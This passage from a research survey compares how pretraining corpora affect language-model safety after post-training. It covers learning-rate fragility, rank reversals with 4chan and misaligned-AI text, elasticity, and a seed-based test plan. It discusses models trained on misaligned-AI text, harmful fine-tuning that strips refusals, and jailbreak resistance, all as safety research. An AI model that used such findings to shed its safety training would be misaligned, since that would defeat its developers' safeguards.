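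They explain the result by what they call progressive sensitivity. The longer a model trains, the more a change of a given size to its parameters damages what it has learned. In their simplified linear network of width d, pretraining learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ². If later training acts like random noise with variance γ² on each parameter, the new feature also adds an expected error of 2dγ²σ. The net change is therefore about

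(2dγ² − σ)σ

and further pretraining does harm once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ². Suppose this threshold is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 lowers the error by 4 and adds 1, which is a clear gain. A feature of strength 0.3 lowers it by 0.09 and adds 0.15, so the model would have been better off without it.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute much of this fragility to the falling learning rate near the end of pretraining. They added random noise to the parameters of several models and measured how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3 3B, sensitivity to the noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. Forgetting during fine-tuning rose at the same point. The evidence is mostly correlational and comes from small models. The falling learning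 rate can't be the whole explanation, since Springer and colleagues trained a series of very small models whose learning rates all fell to zero, and the ones trained on more tokens were still more fragile.

If a lower learning rate makes models fragile, keeping it constant should help. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Compared with the best of the usual schedules at each stage, the model trained at a constant rate scored 0.8 points lower on average before fine-tuning and 1.1 points higher afterward. The two averages come from different benchmarks, so some of the reversal could be due to the choice of tests.

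Using the same fine-tuning recipe on every checkpoint is not a fair safety test if some checkpoints are more fragile than others. Comparing a checkpoint from the middle of one run with the final checkpoint of another would be especially unfair. Comparing checkpoints at the same point in the learning-rate schedule helps, as does repeating the fine-tune at two or three learning rates. If the safety ranking changes with the learning rate, the test does not show which corpus is safer.

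None of these three studies measured refusals or harmful answers. A fragile checkpoint might lose refusals faster in later training, but it might also learn them faster. The late safety text experiment even suggests that more pretraining may reduce the loss of refusals, because the OLMo 2 model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens lost fewer during DPO than the one pretrained on 49 billion.

### Cost and noise

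A short fine-tune takes far more computation than prompting but far less than pretraining. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as generating text. Fraser and colleagues used 14,624 training examples and 440 test requests, so if examples and answers are equally long, one epoch of training takes about 100 times as much computation as generating the answers. If each example is 300 tokens long, that epoch covers 4.4 million tokens. Magnusson and colleagues pretrained their largest models on about 100 billion tokens, roughly 23,000 times as many.

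Noise is a bigger problem. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that Llama fulfilled ranged from 73 to 82 percent, although the data and settings were identical. For five runs, a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 4. With that much noise, a developer would need at least five fine-tuning runs per checkpoint to detect a 5-point difference reliably. Results also varied across repeated tests of the same model, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

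| Safety probe | Extra work per checkpoint | Added sources of noise | Common way to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sampling | None | Random sampling | The model continues text instead of answering |
| Fixed prompt | Almost none | Wording, examples, option order | Rambling counts as safe |
| Activation steering | Finding a direction | Choice of examples and layers | Equal strength shifts models by different amounts |
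| Short SFT | Several small training runs | Fine-tuning seed | All scores end up near zero, or the recipe favors one corpus |
| SFT plus further training | Several longer runs | Seeds at each stage | The result holds only for that recipe |

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so a developer can repeat it with several seeds. But this doesn't reduce the variation between pretraining runs, which affects every row of the table.

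## When the rankings agree, when they reverse, and why

Tests of base models usually rank two corpora correctly when the difference in behavior is large, but post-training often changes the order when the difference is small. A few reversals are larger, and the clearest of these involve corpora with many examples of the harm that the test measures. No single explanation covers every case, so developers should test corpora under conditions close to the planned use. Some comparisons will still not show which corpus is better.

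### The experiments side by side

Each cell in the middle three columns gives the data choice that looked safer. "No data" means nobody ran that kind of test on the models. Most teams pretrained each model only once, so the last column can't fully account for variation between pretraining runs.

| Experiment and choice | Base model | Prompted, steered or specially decoded | Fine-tuned | Reversal | Larger than noise? |
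|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues: toxicity filter or full C4 | Filter | Filter | No data | No | Probably |
| Longpre and colleagues: toxicity filter or full C4 | Filter | No data | Full C4, at recognizing toxicity | Yes, but on a different task | Only with the strictest filter |
| O'Brien and colleagues: biology filter or unfiltered text | Filter | Tie when the prompt contains the facts | Filter | No | Yes |
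| Prabhumoye and colleagues: sentence labels or toxicity filter | Filter | Labels | No data | Yes | Probably |
| Korbak and colleagues: conditional or unlikelihood training, for toxicity | Conditional | Unlikelihood, under attack | No data | Yes | Unknown |
| Li and colleagues: 10% 4chan text or none | None | 4chan | 4chan | Yes | Yes after DPO, unclear after SFT |
| Maini and colleagues: safety pretraining or ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining | No | Yes, except right after instruction tuning |
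| Sam and colleagues: safety material from the start or after 20% of training | After 20% | From the start | Depends on decoding | Yes | Unknown |
| *Alignment Pretraining*: aligned-AI text or none | Aligned text | No data | Aligned text | No | Yes |
| *Alignment Pretraining*: misaligned-AI text throughout, or AI text filtered out | Filtered | No data | Misaligned text | Yes | Depends on the system prompt |
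| Lu and colleagues, OLMo 2: late safety text or web text | No data | No data | Tie after SFT, safety text after DPO | No | Yes, across fine-tuning seeds |
| Lu and colleagues, Pythia: late safety text or web text | No data | No data | Web text after SFT, safety text after DPO | Yes | Unclear after SFT, yes after DPO |
| Minder and colleagues: reflections throughout or none | Tie | Reflections, on values | Reflections | No | Yes, on values |

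Only the 4chan experiment applied raw sampling, prompting, steering, SFT and DPO to the same set of corpora. The reversal it found is therefore the best documented, but there is no comparable result to check it against.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the ranking of two models was more likely to hold after post-training when the gap between them was larger. The paper's eleven data mixes form 55 pairs. On the article questions, 17 pairs differed by less than 10 points before post-training. After post-training, when the models were given only instructions for answering, 8 of those pairs reversed, about as many as chance would produce. Of the 38 pairs with larger gaps, one reversed. On the textbook questions, which had no matching training documents, 8 of 17 close pairs and 2 of the other 38 reversed.

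All three reversals across larger gaps involve the model trained on misaligned-AI text throughout pretraining, although one of them is within the noise. Each model belongs to ten of the 55 pairs, so these counts are less certain than counts from 55 independent comparisons would be. Ten points is not a general threshold, since DPO reversed a 15-point gap on RealToxicityPrompts in the 4chan experiment.

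### Recognizing a harm and producing it

Raw sampling measures how often a model produces harmful text. Steering requires the model to represent the harm clearly enough for a developer to shift the model away from it, and the same may be true of DPO. Examples of a harm in the pretraining data can strengthen both the model's tendency to produce that harm and its representation of it, which makes the base model look worse and the treated model look better.

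The model pretrained on more harmful text starts with a worse score, and the order reverses only if treatment more than closes that gap. The next table applies this to four cases, in points of toxicity or misalignment.

| Corpus with more harmful text, and its rival | Starting gap | Extra improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% 4chan or none, DPO, ToxiGen | 8.1 behind | 19.5 | 11.4 ahead |
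| Misaligned-AI text throughout, or unfiltered | 6.1 behind | 14.1 | 8.0 ahead |
| Misaligned-AI text in the final stage, or unfiltered | 28.8 behind | 18.0 | 10.8 behind |
| Full C4 or strictest toxicity filter, steering | 27 behind | 11 | 16 behind |

The model trained on more harmful text improved more in every case, partly because it had more room to improve. If a treatment removed the same fraction of the harm from both models, the gap would shrink without reversing. But the relative reductions were also larger in the models trained on more harmful text. DPO cut ToxiGen toxicity by 45 percent in the 4chan model and 6 percent in the clean one. Post-training cut misalignment by 47 percent in the model with misaligned text throughout, 38 percent in the one with such text at the end, and 22 percent in the unfiltered model.

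Late misaligned text therefore fits the explanation better than its final ranking suggests. It also seems to have made the model more responsive to post-training, but the model started too far behind to catch up. The filtered model fits too, since post-training hardly changed its rate.

Welbl and colleagues' filtering experiment fits this explanation less well. Steering achieved similar relative reductions in toxicity with and without the filter, so the additional toxic text gave no advantage by this measure. The explanation also fails when the share of toxic text is too high. Li and colleagues found that recognition of toxic statements kept improving up to a 25 percent share of 4chan text, while steering worked best at 10 percent. Accurate recognition is therefore not a sufficient measure of alignability, so a developer can't choose a corpus by linear-probe accuracy alone.

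### Timing and the match with post-training data

Text near the end of pretraining often has the strongest effect on how the model later behaves. The best evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who varied the order of the training data. The same safety text protected refusals when it came last but gave no benefit when ordinary web pages followed it. Late text also changed the base models in *Alignment Pretraining* the most, and late reflections protected against jailbreaks at least as well as early ones.

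But recency doesn't explain the results on values, where Minder and colleagues' model given reflections throughout pretraining did much better than the one given the same reflections only in midtraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the models that moved ahead in the clear reversals also had the synthetic text throughout, although they were trained on eleven times as much of it. Perhaps refusal depends more on recent text and values more on long exposure. Minder and colleagues measured both, and their results suggest this, but the model with late reflections had only a small advantage on jailbreaks, and they trained each version only once.

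Post-training data can also determine which differences become visible. Early reflections showed an advantage on the AI-risk dilemmas only when the SFT answers used the same constitution and a similar voice. A mismatch with the post-training data may also explain why, in *Alignment Pretraining*, post-training raised misalignment in all six models with aligned-AI text, since the safety examples were mostly about misuse by users.

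But a reversal doesn't require a close match. DPO on general preferences produced the large 4chan reversal, and Lu and colleagues found that late safety text reduced the loss of refusals even when the later training was on arithmetic. Matching post-training data seems to matter most for values a developer wants the assistant to adopt, and less for a behavior SFT already teaches directly.

### Decoding, floor effects and noise

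Some rankings reverse without further training. Adding a label to the prompt changed the order of Prabhumoye and colleagues' models, and using SafeBeam changed the order of Sam and colleagues' models. In both cases, the model had learned a signal in pretraining that only one of the tests used. The best corpus therefore depends on whether the developer will use that signal in the finished product and whether someone else could remove it.

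Adversarial prompts can also change the ranking. Conditional training produced the least toxic text in ordinary samples, but unlikelihood training resisted adversarial prompts better. Korbak also notes this exception in the thesis version of the work. Ordinary samples measure average behavior and adversarial prompts measure resistance to attack, so a developer needs both tests.

Scores close to the limits of a test can hide a difference or make a random one look important. Maini and colleagues' models were almost tied near one limit after instruction tuning, but clearly different after training on math problems. Near the opposite limit, both branches of the most fully trained OLMo 2 model refused more than 99 percent of AdvBench requests after DPO, so AdvBench could not show whether safety text still helped. On the unsafe XSTest prompts, where scores were further from the limit, the safety-text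 branch's refusal rate was 4 points lower than the web-text branch's.

Noise probably caused many reversals among the six mixes with aligned-AI text. But it can't easily explain the 4chan result after DPO, because the gaps there are large on both toxicity tests.

### Do models return to their pretraining behavior?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are "elastic", meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull an aligned model back toward its pretraining behavior. If so, when safety training has reversed the ranking of two models, further fine-tuning might return them to the order they had as base models.

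Their theory treats a language model as a compressor. A model that gives the actual next token a high probability can encode a text in fewer bits, so worse compression means worse prediction. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a small new dataset. If c₁ and c₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, the main theorem says

dc₂/dl = Θ(k · dc₁/dl), with k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|

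where Θ means "proportional, up to a constant factor". As the new dataset grows, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* saw about 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion during SFT, so k would be around 140.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. The theorem assumes a particular distribution of probability across possible texts, and they call this assumption their main theoretical limitation. The theorem also describes one model trained on all three datasets together, so the order of the data has no effect, whereas real post-training happens in sequence.

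To test "resistance", one of two parts of the idea covered by the experiments, the researchers saved three checkpoints during SFT and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forward) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (backward). Backward training gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different answers, so the backward loss could be lower simply because the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict.

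In the "rebound" experiments, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started safer, but they lost safety faster and ended up less safe. This is a rank reversal caused by the amount of alignment data, not the pretraining corpus. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

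Several results from other experiments fit elasticity:

- Training on math problems returned Maini and colleagues' standard model to 88 percent of its base attack success rate.
- Benign fine-tuning undid circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment but did not restore knowledge that was missing from the pretraining data.
- Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then fine-tuned them on data from various years. Each year between the pretraining data and the test still cost an average of 0.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but less than 0.1 at 20 million. This experiment measured ability, not safety, but it also suggests that pretraining leaves effects that fine-tuning doesn't remove, especially in larger models.

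Other results do not fit the theory. In *Alignment Pretraining*, misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels after a long benign fine-tuning run, with no general return to the base models' rates. The order control by Lu and colleagues is a more direct problem. Both branches saw the same amounts of the same data, so dataset size alone predicts equal losses of refusal, but the losses were 21 and 36 points. Their OLMo 2 model with 4 trillion tokens of pretraining also lost less refusal than the one with 49 billion, while more pretraining increased rebound in TinyLlama. But one team trained on general preferences and the other on deliberately unsafe examples.

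Elasticity is therefore a reasonable warning, but it predicts rankings poorly. It matters most for the 4chan model, which was more toxic as a base model but safer after DPO. Nobody has tested whether further fine-tuning would bring back the base model's behavior, which would make the clean corpus the safer choice again.

### A test plan for choosing between two corpora

These results suggest a sequence that starts with cheap tests but doesn't rely on them for close decisions.

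1. **Define the decision.** Write down the harms that matter, the planned post-training and decoding, who will be able to fine-tune the model, and the smallest gap worth acting on. Set limits for over-refusal and lost ability as well.
2. **Pretrain small models.** Use the same architecture, number of tokens and learning-rate schedule for both corpora, with three seeds each.
3. **Screen the base models.** Use raw sampling and one fixed assistant prompt, and include harmless requests. Reject a corpus at this stage only if it is more than 20 points worse on both tests and doesn't contain more examples of the harm than its rival.
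4. **Apply SFT and then DPO.** Fine-tune each pretrained model with three seeds, and test it after each stage. Count harmful answers, refusals and rambling separately.
5. **Train further on harmless data.** Repeat the safety tests afterward. If the weights will be public, also test harmful fine-tuning, and don't rely on special decoding or steering that a user can switch off.
6. **Change the settings.** Repeat the deciding test with another learning rate, another reasonable system prompt and any other decoding method that the product might use.
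7. **Confirm the result in a larger model.** This is particularly important for values, where Minder and colleagues' smaller models missed most of the difference.

The 20-point limit in step 3 is a rule of thumb from one family of models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, no pair with a larger gap between base models clearly reversed under the instructions-only prompt. Step 4 includes DPO because testing after SFT alone would have missed most of the 4chan advantage and all of the benefit of late safety text. Lu and colleagues ran one of the checks in step 6 by reducing the DPO learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. Both branches then lost less of their refusal behavior, but the safety-text branch kept its advantage.

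The number of seeds follows from two sources of variation. Let σₚ be the standard deviation between pretraining runs and σ_f the standard deviation between fine-tuning seeds. With P pretraining runs per corpus and F fine-tuning runs for each, the standard error of the difference between two corpora is

√( 2 ( σₚ²/P + σ_f²/(PF) ) )

The next table assumes σₚ is 2 points, as in Magnusson and colleagues' capability tests, and σ_f is 4 points, as in the noisiest case from Fraser and colleagues. The last column is twice the standard error.

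| Pretraining runs per corpus | Fine-tuning runs for each | Standard error | Smallest clear gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

With only one pretraining run per corpus, adding more fine-tuning seeds cannot make a 5-point gap clear. A reasonable minimum is three pretraining runs per corpus, with three fine-tuning seeds each. A developer who has to estimate the variation from only three runs per corpus should require a gap of about 2.8 standard errors instead of 2. The calculation leaves out errors from the choice of test prompts, which a larger prompt set can reduce.

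Some results should stop the decision:

- **The scores are near zero, 100 percent or the guessing rate.** The test can't rank the corpora, so the developer needs a harder or clearer one.
- **The gap is within the noise.** The corpora are tied on safety, and the developer can choose by ability or cost, or pay for more runs.
- **The order changes with the learning rate, prompt or decoding.** The developer should use the settings planned for release, and make no choice if those settings are still open.
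- **The apparently safer model rambles more or refuses too many harmless requests.** A lower attack success rate isn't enough to choose it.
- **Further fine-tuning reverses the order.** The choice then depends on who controls the model after release.

### The plan applied to one case

Suppose a developer is choosing between two corpora from *Alignment Pretraining*. One has most discussion of AI filtered out, and the other is unfiltered, with documents about misaligned AI added throughout. The published results cover part of the plan, with one pretraining run per corpus. The last column shows each gap divided by a standard error that combines the variation across question formats with an assumed 2 points of variation between pretraining runs.

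| Test | Filtered | Misaligned text throughout | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, article questions | 30.9% | 50.8% | 6.3 |
| Base model, textbook questions | 21.7% | 40.1% | 5.8 |
| Post-trained, instructions only, article questions | 30.8% | 26.9% | 1.2 |
| Post-trained, instructions only, textbook questions | 24.6% | 19.0% | 1.8 |
| Post-trained, HHH prompt, article questions | 27.7% | 20.9% | 2.1 |
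| Post-trained, HHH prompt, textbook questions | 23.1% | 14.5% | 2.6 |

The base-model tests clearly favor the filtered corpus. Under step 3, however, the developer would keep both corpora, because the gaps are slightly below 20 points and the other corpus contains far more examples of the harm. The 50.8 percent rate is also close to chance.

After post-training, the corpus with misaligned text does better on every test. With instructions only, neither gap is clear, but with the HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) prompt, both exceed two standard errors, one of them narrowly. These four results all come from the same two pretraining runs, so they aren't independent. A developer who plans to use such a system prompt has a tentative reason to prefer misaligned text, while one who doesn't has no clear reason to prefer either corpus.

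Two more pretraining runs per corpus would cost about $140,000 at the researchers' estimate of $35,000 each. If the gaps stayed the same, the HHH gap on the article questions would rise to 2.9 standard errors, but the instructions-only gap would reach only 1.7. Making the instructions-only gap clear would take about six runs per corpus, for a total of $420,000.

Before doing this, the developer should look for a third option. With the HHH prompt, the model trained on filtered data with aligned-AI text throughout had misalignment rates of 7.3 percent on the article questions and 5.9 percent on the textbook questions. These rates are lower than those of the model with misaligned text by 4.5 and 2.8 standard errors, respectively. Its average ability score was also slightly higher, at 47 percent compared with 46. The aligned documents also discuss the rejected option, so they may teach the base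 model to recognize that option without making the model more likely to choose it.

It therefore makes sense to drop both original candidates and keep testing the third. It still needs to be tested on harmful requests and for over-refusal, and its lower grade-school math score (24 percent, compared with 35 percent for the filtered model) could rule it out for some uses.
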